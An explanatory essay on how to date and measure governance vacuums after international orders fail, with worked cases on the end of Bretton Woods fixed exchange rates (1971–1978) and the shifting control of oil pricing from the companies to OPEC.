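# How long governance vacuums last after an international rule-setting order breaks down

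## What is a governance vacuum, and how is its length measured?

A governance vacuum is the period after an international rule-setting order stops working and before another rule takes its place. An order consists of shared rules, such as those that set what one currency is worth against another, which radio frequency a ship may use, or who may hand out internet addresses, together with the body or practice that makes and applies them. It exists only so far as the main actors in the field expect each other to follow the rules. An order can stop working when its central rule expires, when a powerful member repudiates that rule, or when nobody can enforce it any longer.

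Two historians can agree on every fact of an episode and still differ by a factor of ten on how long the vacuum lasted, because they use different events to mark the end of the old order and the start of the new one.

### What has to end

Political scientists usually call such an order a regime. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) defines a regime as the principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which "actors' expectations converge," whether or not they are written down. Principles are beliefs about how the world works and what is right. Norms are general rights and duties. Rules are specific requirements or prohibitions, and decision-making procedures are the customary ways of reaching a collective decision.

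Krasner holds that a regime ends when its principles and norms are abandoned. Either a new regime then replaces it or the field has none. If only the rules and procedures change, the regime survives in altered form. People disagree about which kind of change has happened. When trade rules began to give developing countries special terms, the industrial countries treated this as a temporary exception to equal treatment, while speakers for the Third World saw redistribution becoming the new principle. Krasner concedes that observing behaviour cannot settle such a dispute.

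Dating a vacuum requires a test that observation can settle, so the definition relies on a coarser one, whether the central rule has gone. The drawback is that this test can find a vacuum where others see only a change within a regime. Krasner reports John Ruggie's view that the economic upheavals of the 1970s left the basic norms of the postwar order intact. On that view, the end of fixed exchange rates left no vacuum to time, but it did create one under the central-rule test because the rule that fixed the value of currencies had gone.

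Cheating alone does not end a rule. Spies who pose as diplomats and agents who bug embassies weaken the protection of envoys, but they do it secretly, and Krasner takes this as a sign that the principle still stands. When Iran's government approved the seizure of American diplomats, it challenged the rule itself. A rule breaks down only when it is violated with similar openness, or so widely that nobody bothers to hide it.

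An order can also outlast its organisation. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra and colleagues, 2023) cites a dataset in which 200 of the 534 international organisations created since 1815 have died, and *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) also puts the share above one-third. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) rated the vitality of international economic organisations since 1950 and found about 52 percent alive and functioning, about 10 percent dead, and nearly 38 percent "zombies" that merely continue to exist. Gray's later policy brief proposes telling these three conditions apart by comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with their past level.

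A rule and the body that oversees it can end at different times, as two examples show, though these examples do not count vacuums. The most-favoured-nation rule, under which a country offers every member the trade terms it gives its best-treated partner, was a basic norm of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. The World Trade Organization took over in 1995, and *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes the same rule as the bedrock of trade under the new body. The International Monetary Fund, by contrast, outlived the fixed exchange rates it was founded to oversee. In 1982 the political economist Susan Strange wrote in *Cave! hic dragones* that the Fund had largely lost its universal role and found a specialised one among indebted developing countries.

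### Interregnum

The older word for this kind of gap is interregnum, which originally had a precise meaning. According to the encyclopedia entry *Interrex, Interregnum*, which follows Livy, after Romulus died the Roman senate divided its hundred members into tens and took one man from each group. These ten held the royal power in turn for five days each, so a full round took fifty days. Because Rome always had a ruler even without a king, the Roman interregnum was an interim arrangement, meaning a temporary rule, contract or custom that people use while lasting rules are missing.

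The modern sense of "interregnum" comes from Antonio Gramsci, the Italian communist whom Mussolini's government imprisoned. In a 1930 note included in *Selections from the Prison Notebooks*, he described a ruling class that had lost the consent of the masses and kept only its power to coerce. The crisis, he wrote, was that "the old is dying and the new cannot be born". He thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that the interregnum would end in a restoration of the old.

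For decades few people used the passage. *Interregnum as a Legal and Political Concept* traces its revival from the 1980s, when writers applied it to apartheid South Africa, to the Syrian civil war. Hobson (2025), in *Memes and monsters of the interregnum*, finds that it became popular mainly after the 2008 financial crisis, and that most users have since reduced the idea to an "analytical meme".

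Sanahuja's *Interregnum* (2025) draws on Rune Møller Stahl's definition of an interregnum as a long period in which a dominant order is exhausted and no social force can yet build another. The old order's institutions and ideas remain, but they have lost the legitimacy and effect that held it together. Sanahuja applies this definition to the whole liberal international order and dates the start of its crisis to 2008. He compares the current period with the interwar interregnum, which ended only with the defeat of the Axis in 1945.

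He grants that commentators and think tanks often use the word imprecisely. The historian Adam Tooze raises a deeper objection in *Built not born*, arguing that calling the present an interregnum assumes a new order will follow. He discusses a chart of economic history that shows the period since 2008 as a grey band with an end already drawn but not dated. Achcar (2024), in *A Critique of Adam Tooze's Take on Gramsci*, answers that "cannot be born" is very different from "not yet born". This seems right as a reading of Gramsci, who had his own doubts about how the crisis would end. Tooze's point still holds as a warning about measurement, because we can know only the minimum length of a gap that is still open.

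Sanahuja wants the concept of an interregnum to cover technology, production, institutions and ideas together, over decades. An interregnum that broad could have no single end date, so a measurable vacuum has to be limited to one field and one central rule.

### Four dates

The **breakdown date** is the day the central rule lapsed, a main actor repudiated it, or it became unenforceable. The **settled-practice date** is when the main actors began to follow a new rule, written or unwritten, that lasted. The **agreement date** is when the parties adopted the text of the lasting new rules, and the **legal-force date** is when those rules became binding.

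Strictly, a vacuum runs from breakdown to settled practice, since from then on another rule is in place. The dates on paper can fall well after that, or before it, if a treaty creates the practice. Some practices never get a treaty at all. The distance between the two paper dates can itself be long. Cihon and colleagues give the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, three years of negotiation and then another eight before it entered into force. (By the calendar it was a little over seven, from December 1997 to February 2005.)

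An invented case shows how much the choice matters. Five countries share a fishing ground under a quota that a joint commission sets each year. On 1 January the country with the largest fleet announces that it will ignore the quota, and within days the others ignore it too. On 1 March the five fisheries ministers sign a declaration that restores the quota at a lower level, and newspapers report that the crisis is over. By May every fleet is exceeding the new quota. On 1 July the captains begin to take turns, a week for each fleet, because their nets keep getting tangled. Nobody has ordered this, but the fleets keep to it. The governments write the arrangement into a treaty the following year, and the treaty receives the last ratification it needs four years after that.

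| Event | Date | Months since breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fleet's government repudiates the quota (breakdown) | 1 January, year 1 | 0 |
| Ministers sign their declaration (false ending) | 1 March, year 1 | 2 |
| Fleets begin taking turns (settled practice) | 1 July, year 1 | 6 |
| Governments adopt the treaty text (agreement) | 1 September, year 2 | 20 |
| Treaty becomes binding (legal force) | 1 November, year 6 | 70 |

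The measured length of a governance vacuum depends on which date is used. A captain will say the ground went without rules for six months, a diplomat will say twenty, and a treaty lawyer will say seventy, and all three are right. Comparing the captain's figure for one field with the lawyer's for another therefore does not show that the first field recovered faster.

The ministers' declaration is a false ending, an agreement that people hail as the new order but that soon fails. Krasner, following Robert Keohane, distinguishes agreements, which are often one-off deals, from regimes, which exist to make such deals easier. A signature proves that there is an agreement, but only what the signatories do afterwards shows whether their expectations have converged.

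Settled practice, too, can be dated reliably only in hindsight. In August of year 1, nobody on the fishing ground could have known whether taking turns was the new rule or an interim arrangement that would last until autumn. No fixed number of months distinguishes a rule from an interim arrangement, so a settled-practice date for a recent case is always provisional.

Suppose instead that the commission had dissolved on 1 January, but its members had already agreed to keep last year's quota until a successor body met. The captains would then have had a rule to follow every day of the year. This is a handover without a gap, in which the rule-setter changes but some rule always applies. Counting it as a vacuum of zero months in a comparison would be a mistake, because nothing broke down.

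A field that has never had a shared rule has no breakdown date, so strictly speaking it has no vacuum, however lawless it is. This distinction matters for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Cihon and colleagues, who used Krasner's definition in their study of AI, found that global regulation in 2020 was nascent and fragmented, which describes a field still acquiring its first rules.

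### Vacuums that have not ended

Statisticians who study durations, such as weeks of unemployment or survival after an illness, often know only that a value lies within some range. They call such an observation censored, as the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains. In *A Survival Analysis of the Duration of Olympic Records* (2012), for example, a record that still stands is censored because we know how long it has lasted so far but not when an athlete will break it. Similarly, a vacuum that opened twenty years ago and remains open should be recorded as lasting "at least twenty years".

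Leaving out vacuums that have not ended would make vacuums look shorter than they are, because the longest are the most likely to be ongoing. Statistical methods can include these cases without assuming that every open vacuum will close, which answers part of Tooze's objection.

*Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) calls this right-censoring and distinguishes it from interval-censoring, where the analyst knows only that an event fell between two dates. For example, if the captains' logbooks showed only that the weekly turns began between May and September, the analyst would know that the vacuum lasted four to eight months, but not its exact length.

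### When did it start?

In the fishing example, the breakdown can be dated to a single day. Real orders often can't be dated so precisely, and one study suggests that how an order began affects how sharply it ends. Seddon (2020), in *The Fate of International Monetary Systems*, compared four monetary systems by the share of members that remained in each, year by year. The two that governments had negotiated collapsed, while the two that had grown out of trade and finance without a founding design declined over decades. The negotiated systems were the gold-exchange standard between the wars (1922–1936) and the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates (1958–1978). The others were the Latin Union (1865–1927), a group of countries with coinages modelled on the French franc, and the Sterling Area (1931–1979), whose members held their reserves in pounds.

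The explanation starts with a leading country that wants others to bear the cost of correcting trade and payment imbalances. In a negotiated order, the leader already shares institutions with the other members, so it involves them in managing the system. Joint credits hide the imbalances, and officials make the system look healthier than it is. The members grow more resentful, until the leader finds the arrangement too costly to maintain and abandons it. In a spontaneous order, the leader prefers to deal with each member separately, on terms it keeps secret from the rest. In 1954, British officials were anxious to prevent even a committee of Sterling Area members, because they feared it would want a say in policy. Dealing with members separately avoids an open revolt, but nobody updates the rules, and dissatisfied members gradually leave, one at a time.

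Seddon presents this as a reversal of Oran Young's older view that negotiated orders generally withstand rapid social change better than spontaneous ones. The evidence is only four cases, all concerning money, so the pattern is best treated as a hypothesis for oil or radio.

Even his "collapses" are open to argument over dates. Britain abandoned gold in September 1931, but a remaining group of countries, the gold bloc, kept the system going until 1936, so estimates of when this supposedly sudden breakdown happened can differ by five years. The range is far wider for the Latin Union. Seddon places the main years of decline between 1868 and 1885, says that the union had lost much of its significance by the First World War, and records its dissolution in 1927. An analyst who counts from 1885 will get a vacuum 42 years longer than one who counts from 1927. The later date may even yield no vacuum,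 if members had settled into other practices before the formal end. The day a leading member openly repudiates the central rule is a defensible start date, but if the rule wore away gradually, both the start date and the length of the vacuum are ranges.

Strange would have distrusted attempts to date a governance vacuum even more. She thought the study of regimes was a fad, imprecise, biased towards order, too centred on states and, most relevant here, "essentially static". In her view, the arrangements scholars call regimes rest on bargaining power and national interest, and they give way when either shifts. She also wrote that Americans saw the world before 1971 as more stable than anyone else did. Countries that lived by exporting coffee, copper or tin had already been through several booms and busts, so for them another shock was hardly a break with a stable past.

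A later reply, *Cave 'Cave! Hic dragones'*, argues that she exaggerated how static a picture the concept requires, and Krasner did allow for regimes that weaken without ending. But her criticism still limits what a breakdown date can mean. The date marks when a rule visibly failed, and the shift in power that undid it may have come years earlier. The date also applies only to the actors whose expectations the rule had governed. A tin exporter who had never enjoyed the old stability, for example, would have no reason to start counting from the same day. Anyone giving a breakdown date therefore needs to name the rule that failed and the main actors who had been following it.

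## How long did exchange rates go without agreed rules after 1971?

The monetary rule that failed was Article IV of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, which obliged each member to hold its currency at a declared value. The finance ministers and central bank governors of the Group of Ten industrial countries took most of the system's big decisions. The United States stopped supporting the rule on 15 August 1971. A lasting practice began about 19 months later, governments agreed on a text after about 53 months, and the text became law after a little over 79 months. Some economists would say that the period without agreed rules has not ended.

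### The par value system

Delegates from 44 countries designed the system at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944. Each member declared a "par value" for its currency in gold or US dollars. The United States sold gold to foreign monetary authorities at $35 an ounce, so a currency with a fixed price in dollars also had a fixed price in gold. The *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1945) required each member to keep exchange rates in everyday currency dealings on its territory within 1 percent of parity. A member could propose a new par value only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", a term that nobody ever defined. The Fund could not object while a member's changes added up to 10 percent or less of the original value. It could object to a further change of up to 10 percent, but had to answer within 72 hours if the member asked. It had no deadline for larger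 changes. A member that went ahead over an objection lost the right to borrow from the Fund.

To keep the mark within 1 percent of its official dollar price, the Bundesbank, West Germany's central bank, had to sell marks for dollars when traders preferred marks. It could then ask Washington to exchange those dollars for gold. Owen Humpage, in *The Smithsonian Agreement*, sees a basic flaw in this system. The world needed more and more dollars as reserves, but every extra dollar made the promise of gold less believable. By 1961, outstanding dollar claims had begun to exceed the US gold stock.

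Edwin Truman's *The End of the Bretton Woods International Monetary System* (2017) puts more weight on how fast private money could cross borders. The Bundesbank bought $1 billion on 4 May 1971 and another billion in the first hour of trading the next day. West Germany then let the mark float, leaving its price to the market, and the Netherlands did the same with the guilder. Canada had already been floating its dollar for a year. Ministers could set a new gold price and carry on if the old price was the problem, but if the problem was the flow of money, traders could attack the new price as easily as the old one.

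### From the gold window to the float

On the evening of 15 August 1971 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would "suspend temporarily" the conversion of dollars into gold. He also froze wages and prices for 90 days and put a 10 percent surcharge on imports. Nixon and fifteen advisers had settled the plan that weekend at Camp David, aiming to address inflation and unemployment as well as the balance of payments (Sandra Ghizoni, *Nixon Ends Convertibility of U.S. Dollars to Gold and Announces Wage/Price Controls*). According to Truman, they neither intended nor expected to end the Bretton Woods system, and few foreign officials realised the next morning that it was over.

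The count starts in August, although Canada and West Germany had already floated their currencies, because that was when the United States stopped selling gold. Under Article IV, a country that freely bought and sold gold at the official price counted as meeting its duty to keep exchange rates in line, even if it never traded in currencies. The United States had met its duty this way. Canada's float had not cut the link between other members' dollar parities and gold. That link ended when the United States stopped selling gold and so no longer met its duty under this clause.

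For the next four months the main currencies rose against the dollar, although central banks bought dollars heavily to slow the rise. The United States used the surcharge to press other countries to raise the value of their currencies. It wanted changes big enough to improve its current account (the balance of trade and other current payments) by $13 billion, or 1.2 percent of its GDP. This demand reportedly shocked the rest of the Group of Ten.

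Finance ministers reached a deal on 18 December 1971 at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington. Nixon called it "the most significant monetary agreement in the history of the world". The United States raised its official gold price to $38 an ounce but still refused to sell gold to foreign governments at that price. Other governments revalued, and the dollar fell by about 10.7 percent on average against the other key currencies. The ministers also allowed rates to move within wider bands and promised talks on longer-term reform.

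The Smithsonian Agreement came four months into the governance vacuum but did not end it. Britain floated the pound in June 1972. Other European central banks bought unwanted dollars throughout that year to stop their currencies rising out of their bands. In late January 1973 Italy split its foreign exchange market into two tiers, which led Switzerland to float the franc. Paul Volcker, the US Treasury undersecretary, secretly flew round the world to arrange a second devaluation of the dollar, by 10 percent, which the United States announced on 12 February. Japan then floated the yen.

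The second devaluation held for less than three weeks. European governments closed their exchange markets on 1 March. Ministers met in Paris on 9 March but failed to agree on rates. On 16 March the Group of Ten and the other members of the European Economic Community accepted that the major currencies would float, at least for an interim period, and the markets reopened three days later. The communiqué said that official intervention "may be useful at appropriate times", which encouraged governments to trade currencies to keep markets orderly but did not require them to. Most continental European countries floated together, keeping a version of the old rule by holding their currencies steady against one another. The vacuum was therefore in the rates between that group and the dollar, the yen, the pound and the other independent floaters.

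Settled practice dates from March 1973, because the main currencies have floated against one another ever since. Hardly any officials saw it that way at the time. On 27 March, the committee in charge of monetary reform declared that the future regime should still rest on "stable but adjustable par values". The United States did not establish its new par value with the Fund until October 1973, seven months after the dollar began to float. Truman finds that by the Fund's annual meeting in Nairobi in late September, few countries would commit to returning to fixed rates. That autumn is probably the earliest an observer could have had any confidence that the float would last.

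The 19 months from August 1971 to March 1973 were uneven. For the first four, the main currencies floated without agreed rules. The Smithsonian Agreement of December 1971 then set new parities but did not restore the dollar's convertibility into gold, and over the next fifteen months more and more governments abandoned the rule they professed to follow. There is also a case for counting from March 1973, on the view that the agreement repaired the old rule. The rule then broke for good at the same moment that floating began, which leaves no gap at all. But that count leaves out the months of floating in 1971 and treats the old rule as repaired even though gold convertibility never returned.

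### The Committee of Twenty

The reform talks promised at the Smithsonian took seven months to set up because governments had to settle who would attend. The United States no longer wanted to negotiate in the Group of Ten, where it had often faced eight European governments with little support from Canada or Japan. On 26 July 1972 the Fund's governors created a Committee of Twenty, which was modelled on the Fund's twenty-member executive board and brought developing countries into the talks. According to the IMF's *Annual Report 1974* (1974), the committee's ministers met six times in the following two years, their deputies met twelve times, and seven technical groups worked on the details.

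They agreed on many points. Countries would return to par values but change them more readily, and could float with the Fund's approval. The special drawing right (SDR), which the Fund had begun to issue in 1970, would become the main reserve asset, and gold would matter less.

Governments disagreed over who had to act when payments got out of balance. Under par values, a country in deficit runs down its reserves and must eventually do something, while a country in surplus accumulates reserves and can wait. The United States was an exception because it could pay for a deficit in dollars, which other central banks then held. France and its European partners wanted the United States to settle its deficits in SDRs or some other reserve asset instead. The United States would accept that duty only if surplus countries also came under pressure to act.

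In November 1972 the United States proposed the Volcker plan, which would give each country a base level of reserves. If a country's reserves rose too far above the base and it did nothing, it would lose the right to convert foreign currency into reserve assets and might face other penalties, such as trade restrictions. European negotiators preferred to judge countries by the "basic balance", the current account plus long-term capital flows. Neither side moved far enough to reach an agreement. Volcker later recalled that at a meeting of deputies in Paris in early September 1973, his French counterpart, Claude Pierre-Brossolette, opened a copy of the *Financial Times* while Volcker was making the American case. Later that month the French finance minister, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, called for a one-year suspension of all negotiations.

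At its Rome meeting in January 1974, the committee gave up on full reform and decided to deal with a few urgent matters first. The official reason was that oil prices had jumped the previous October and nobody could predict any country's balance of payments. Truman rejects this explanation, pointing out that the talks had reached their impasse before the Nairobi meeting, and so before the oil shock. He knew the talks at first hand as assistant to the chairman of the technical group that examined the Volcker plan, though he was on the American side and the newspaper story is Volcker's own. The dates support him, but they don't show whether the two sides would have tried again in a calmer year.

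The committee delivered its final report on 14 June 1974. Its *Outline of Reform* described a system that members might one day adopt and proposed immediate steps. By the autumn few people were discussing the long run. Wallich and Truman (1974), in *The Annual Meetings of the Governors of the I.M.F. and World Bank*, reported to the Federal Reserve that the world economy's immediate problems had dominated the speeches and private talks. During those meetings the governors passed an IMF resolution dissolving the committee on 2 October.

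One of the immediate steps was a set of guidelines for floating, which the Fund's executive directors approved on 13 June. The IMF's *Guidelines for the Management of Floating Exchange Rates* (1974) asked governments to smooth out sharp daily and weekly swings, and not to push a falling currency lower or a rising one higher. A government that wanted to steer towards a target rate was to consult the Fund first. The Fund would compare the target with a "medium-term norm", the rate likely to balance the country's underlying payments over about four years. No government would have to hold a rate "against strong market pressure". The drafters avoided the word "rules" because of the guidelines' "tentative and experimental character".

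The same package created an Interim Committee of ministers to advise on the system until a permanent council could take over. Governments never set up the council. The Interim Committee was renamed in 1999 and still operates.

### The old Article IV and the new one

The guidelines state, "The Fund cannot legally authorize floating". The old Article IV had no provision for it. Each member had to have a par value and keep exchange dealings on its territory within the permitted margin of that value. A government that floated its currency let dealings take place at whatever price the market reached, so it breached the second duty as soon as the price left the margin. The Fund could object to a new par value or approve one, but it could not excuse a member from maintaining one.

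The Fund therefore based the guidelines on a vaguer part of the same article, which obliged members to work with it "to promote exchange stability" and to avoid competitive devaluation. The directors recommended only that members use their "best endeavors" to follow the guidelines. In effect, the Fund was advising most of its largest members on how to behave while they were in breach of its treaty.

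The *Outline of Reform* had called for an amendment by February 1975 at the latest, but it took about a year longer. The obstacles were gold and exchange rates, and the main opponents on both were the United States and France. On exchange rates, the United States wanted floating to be lawful in its own right, while France wanted fixed rates to remain the goal. Their officials worked out a compromise in the autumn of 1975. The leaders of France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States met near Paris from 15 to 17 November. In the *Declaration of Rambouillet* (1975), they welcomed the "rapprochement" between the United States and France and expected it to open the way to a wider agreement.

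Much of the compromise was in the word order. Members would now promote "a stable system of exchange rates", where France might have preferred a system of stable exchange rates. Truman calls the result basically an agreement to disagree. The IMF's *Article IV of the Fund's Articles of Agreement* (2006), an overview by its legal department, gives the wording a more definite meaning. It argues that governments had often defended a par value long after it stopped fitting their economies, which produced "rigidity without stability". On this reading, if rates follow underlying conditions, individual rates will move, but the system as a whole should have fewer crises.

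When the executive board saw the draft in December 1975, several directors and staff members complained that its terms were vague, but they had little room to change it. Jacques Wahl, the French director, answered that experience would make the terms precise, as it had with the language of 1944. Thirty years later, the Fund's lawyers reported that the Fund had never tried to define the obligations in its surveillance of individual members.

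The new Article IV, which ministers endorsed in Kingston, Jamaica, on 7 and 8 January 1976, permitted what governments had been doing since March 1973. The IMF's *Press Communiqué of the Interim Committee of the Board of Governors* (1976) describes a system that "recognises an objective of stability" and ties that objective to steadier economic conditions. The article lists the arrangements open to members "under an international monetary system of the kind prevailing on January 1, 1976", one week before the meeting. A member may peg its currency to the SDR or another currency, join a common arrangement with others, or choose a different arrangement. It must tell the Fund what it has chosen, but does not need the Fund's consent.

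It does bar members from pegging to gold and from manipulating exchange rates to block adjustment or gain an unfair competitive advantage. It also requires the Fund to exercise "firm surveillance" over members' exchange rate policies. France won a provision allowing a return to the old system of par values by an 85 percent majority of votes, but the United States held more than 15 percent and could block it.

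Exchange rates went 53 months without agreed rules, counting from the breakdown in August 1971 to the Jamaica agreement in January 1976. Governments still had to finish other parts of the Second Amendment, and Truman dates agreement on the whole package to March 1976, which would add about two months. Countries took another two years to ratify the amendment, which came into force on 1 April 1978.

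| Event | Date | Months since breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| United States ends gold convertibility (breakdown) | 15 August 1971 | 0 |
| Smithsonian Agreement (false ending) | 18 December 1971 | 4 |
| Governors create the Committee of Twenty | 26 July 1972 | 11 |
| Ministers accept general floating (settled practice) | 16 March 1973 | 19 |
| Committee of Twenty puts off full reform | January 1974 | 29 |
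| Fund approves guidelines for floating | 13 June 1974 | 34 |
| Leaders welcome the Franco-American compromise | 17 November 1975 | 51 |
| Ministers endorse the new Article IV (agreement) | 8 January 1976 | 53 |
| Second Amendment enters into force (legal force) | 1 April 1978 | 79 |

Very little changed in the markets during the last 27 months on this list. Governments continued to float or peg their currencies, and the amendment's wording started from the practice of January 1976.

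### What governments did in the meantime, and what it cost

Many officials feared a return to the 1930s, when governments had devalued their currencies and put up trade barriers against one another. In January 1974, as oil bills rose, the Committee of Twenty warned members against "competitive depreciation and the escalation of restrictions on trade and payments", a warning the IMF repeated in *Consultations on Members' Policies in Present Circumstances*. But apart from the American surcharge, which lasted four months, and a defensive one in Denmark, the shock of August 1971 did not lead to new trade barriers. By mid-1974 the IMF saw deficit countries turning to import restrictions more often, though the practice had not spread beyond those with unusually large non-oil deficits. When the IMF asked members to pledge not to use such restrictions without its approval, too few signed for the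 pledge to take effect.

Central banks kept intervening in currency markets whether or not agreed rules were in force. The United States stayed out until July 1972, withdrew again in March 1973, and returned that July after foreign governments, worried about a third fall in the dollar, pressed it to act. In mid-1973 the Federal Reserve and its partners enlarged their swap lines, the credit that central banks offer each other for intervention, by almost half.

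They also restricted inflows of foreign money. West Germany had begun before the breakdown, with reserve requirements on foreigners' bank deposits. Its controls eventually included a ban on paying interest to foreigners, compulsory cash deposits for firms that borrowed abroad, and limits on foreign purchases of German bonds. Humpage records that West Germany and Japan both tightened their restrictions in 1972 and that other countries began to follow. The United States had controls on outflows, which it had introduced as temporary measures in the 1960s, and some of them lasted until the mid-1970s. Truman doubts that the controls achieved much and thinks they at most slowed the integration of financial markets.

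Exchange rates moved a good deal in the first months of the float. The continental European currencies rose against the dollar again from the middle of May 1973. The Fund valued SDRs at market-based rates, so as these currencies rose, the European countries in the joint float became reluctant to settle debts with one another in SDRs. In November the Fund let members use official rates for certain transactions by suspending its rule on equal value for 120 days. The governors later extended the suspension by 240 days.

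Inflation is harder to blame on the lack of agreed rules. In the industrial countries it averaged 7 percent in 1973 and reached 12 percent in the first half of 1974. A worldwide boom, bad harvests and higher oil prices all contributed. The huge growth of reserves probably did too, by weakening the pressure on governments to restrain spending. But central banks had acquired many of those reserves while defending fixed rates. World holdings of foreign exchange rose from $29.1 billion at the end of 1969 to $73.1 billion at the end of 1971, before the float began, and central banks bought still more dollars in 1972 to protect the Smithsonian parities. Any inflation that these reserves caused came from the fixed-rate system and the failed attempt to restore it, and floating was partly a way to prevent more.

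### Did the vacuum end?

Critics call the arrangement that came out of Jamaica a "non-system". John Williamson used the word in *International Monetary Reform*, a paper for a Commonwealth study group in the 1980s. He traced the arrangement to "the negotiating failures of the 1970s" and blamed discontent with it partly on "repeated acute misalignments of exchange rates", meaning rates that strayed far from what economic conditions justified. José Antonio Ocampo's *Resetting the International Monetary (Non)System* likewise describes an ad hoc framework that never became a coherent system. In a later column, Ocampo lists three failures: the United States abandoned the old standard on its own, the major economies failed to agree on lasting new parities, and the Committee of Twenty failed to agree on anything to replace them.

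If that is right, an article that lets each member do as it likes does not end the vacuum. The case would then be censored, with a length of at least 55 years.

Truman argues that the arrangement has "stood the test of time". The Bretton Woods system lasted 26 years, and by 2017 its successor had lasted almost twice as long. It has survived oil shocks, debt crises and the crash of 2008. Edward Bernstein, who had been at Bretton Woods and later became the Fund's first research director, thought in 1976 that the new text gave the Fund more authority in one respect, because the Fund now had to oversee the whole monetary system and could adapt its principles over time.

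Survival alone doesn't settle the matter, since a vacuum can last too. Truman accepts most of the critics' facts, including that the reform failed on all three of its main aims, that surplus countries still feel little pressure to adjust, and that some governments have manipulated their exchange rates for advantage. The ban on manipulation is the strictest duty in the new article, but the Fund can find a breach only if it establishes what the government intended. A critic could fairly say that the article's only strong rule has seldom constrained governments.

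The two sides disagree about how much a rule has to require of governments. Settled practice is a modest test, and floating has met it since March 1973. No government owes the others a particular exchange rate. Each may choose its own arrangement but has to answer the Fund's questions about how it runs it. Finance ministers complain about one another's currencies, but none of them treats a floating rate as a breach. Williamson's misalignments are evidence that the rule is poor, not that it is missing. For exchange rates, 19 months is therefore the better figure, although the rule requires much less of governments than the one it replaced.

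The critics have a stronger case on another rule, gold convertibility, which lapsed on the same evening in August 1971. Until then, the United States had to give gold to foreign monetary authorities that presented dollars. The Committee of Twenty spent much of its time trying to replace that duty with a general obligation to settle imbalances in SDRs or other reserve assets, but it failed. Countries have since had no duty to settle beyond finding some way to finance their payments, so this vacuum is still open.

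## Who set the oil price when the companies, and later OPEC, lost control of it?

Oil sellers and buyers have shared a method for setting the price of a barrel, but no treaty has ever fixed that price as the International Monetary Fund's Article IV once fixed the value of currencies. A few Western companies supplied the method until October 1973, and the governments of the main exporting countries, grouped in the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), then supplied it until 1985. Since about 1988 most sellers have taken their prices from published market quotations.

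Governments took over price-setting from the companies in a day, with no gap. OPEC's common price then failed twice. The first failure lasted 22 to 31 months, until October 1981. After the second, in October 1985, the present pricing method took 27 to 39 months to become the normal one.

### Posted prices

Seven companies, whose successors are mostly Exxon Mobil, Chevron, Shell and BP, dominated the international oil trade after the Second World War. *Squabbling Sisters* (2018) describes the industry's prewar pricing rule, Gulf-plus, under which buyers everywhere paid the Texas price plus freight from the Gulf of Mexico, wherever the oil came from. An Italian refinery buying Persian oil paid freight as if the oil had been shipped from Texas. The rule gradually broke down during the war. By 1945 buyers and sellers in the Persian Gulf were negotiating each deal separately, and the same crude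 could sell at several prices within a short period.

The companies then began to publish posted prices for Middle Eastern crude, the dollar amounts at which they publicly offered to sell a barrel. They shipped most of the oil to their own refineries, so it never reached an outside buyer. They had little need for a secret pact to keep prices in line, because they owned many of the oil concessions jointly, sold one another crude on long contracts, and signed agreements that limited how much each could take. But in 1947 Chevron and Texaco wanted to price Saudi crude at $1.02 a barrel, low enough to win the European market and still sell in the United States, while Exxon and Mobil feared that this would undercut Venezuelan oil.

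In time the posted price mattered mainly for tax. The companies used it to calculate the royalties and income tax they owed to host governments, as the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies explains in *Oil Markets and Prices*. Suppose a company posts a price of $3, spends 20 cents producing the barrel, and owes half the difference in tax. The government gets $1.40 whatever the barrel sells for. The company keeps 40 cents if it sells the barrel for $2, and $1.90 if the market rises and it sells for $3.50.

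A cut in the posted price therefore directly reduced government revenue, and five exporting countries founded OPEC in September 1960 after such cuts. For years the market price stayed below the posted price. By early 1973 the market price had risen above the posted price, according to knak.jp's *OPEC Chronology*, so the companies were collecting a gain that governments did not share under the tax formula.

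### The Gulf governments take over

In October 1973, talks between the Gulf producers and the companies over prices and taxes broke off. A few days later, on 16 October, OPEC's Gulf members raised the posted price by 70 percent on their own authority, as Oil & Gas Journal's *The 1973 oil embargo* recounts. The posted price of the main Gulf crude went from about $3 to $5.12. In December the Gulf members raised it again, to $11.65, effective 1 January 1974.

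The handover from the companies to the governments left no vacuum, because either the old price or the new one applied every day. Until 16 October the companies owed tax on the existing posted price, whether or not talks were going on, and from then on they owed it on the price the governments had set. Tamboezer (1974), in *Government Revenues per Barrel in the OPEC-Countries 1957-1973*, concluded that by September 1973 governments could practically decree an increase without any recognisable influence from the companies.

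The posted price still determined the companies' tax, even while the market was chaotic. On 17 October Arab producers agreed to cut output as a weapon in the war with Israel, and panicking buyers bid more than $15 a barrel at auctions, but a sudden shortage raises prices under any method of setting them.

A better objection is that the governments did not yet own most of the oil. Several acquired 60 percent of their producing industries only in the first half of 1974. OPEC's price then gradually became an administered price, one that the seller decrees and actually charges outsiders. The method of pricing therefore changed more slowly than the price-setter did, though some official price applied throughout.

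### Thirteen prices instead of one

OPEC ministers set an official price for one Saudi crude, Arab Light, and each member added or subtracted a differential for the quality of its own oil. The Iranian revolution disrupted this system in 1979. Iranian exports fell, Saudi Arabia cut its own output in January at the height of the crisis, and buyers bid up spot cargoes, which sellers offer one at a time outside long-term contracts. From April OPEC let its members add surcharges to the official price, and in December its ministers could not agree on a base price.

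By June 1980 Saudi Arabia was charging $28 a barrel while the OPEC average was just under $32, a range that The Christian Science Monitor's *OPEC split on setting basic $32-a-barrel price* called a "free-for-all". In Bali that December, OPEC ministers set the Saudi price at $32 and allowed any member to charge up to $41, as Time reported in *The cartel squabbles and then hikes the cost of crude*. This interim arrangement allowed a nine-dollar range instead of the single price that had once applied. Attempts to reunify prices in May and August 1981 failed.

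The single price returned in October 1981, after some experts had thought it gone for good. *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse* (Gately, 1986) quotes Fereidun Fesharaki's judgment from earlier in 1981 that price unity "seems to have permanently disappeared".

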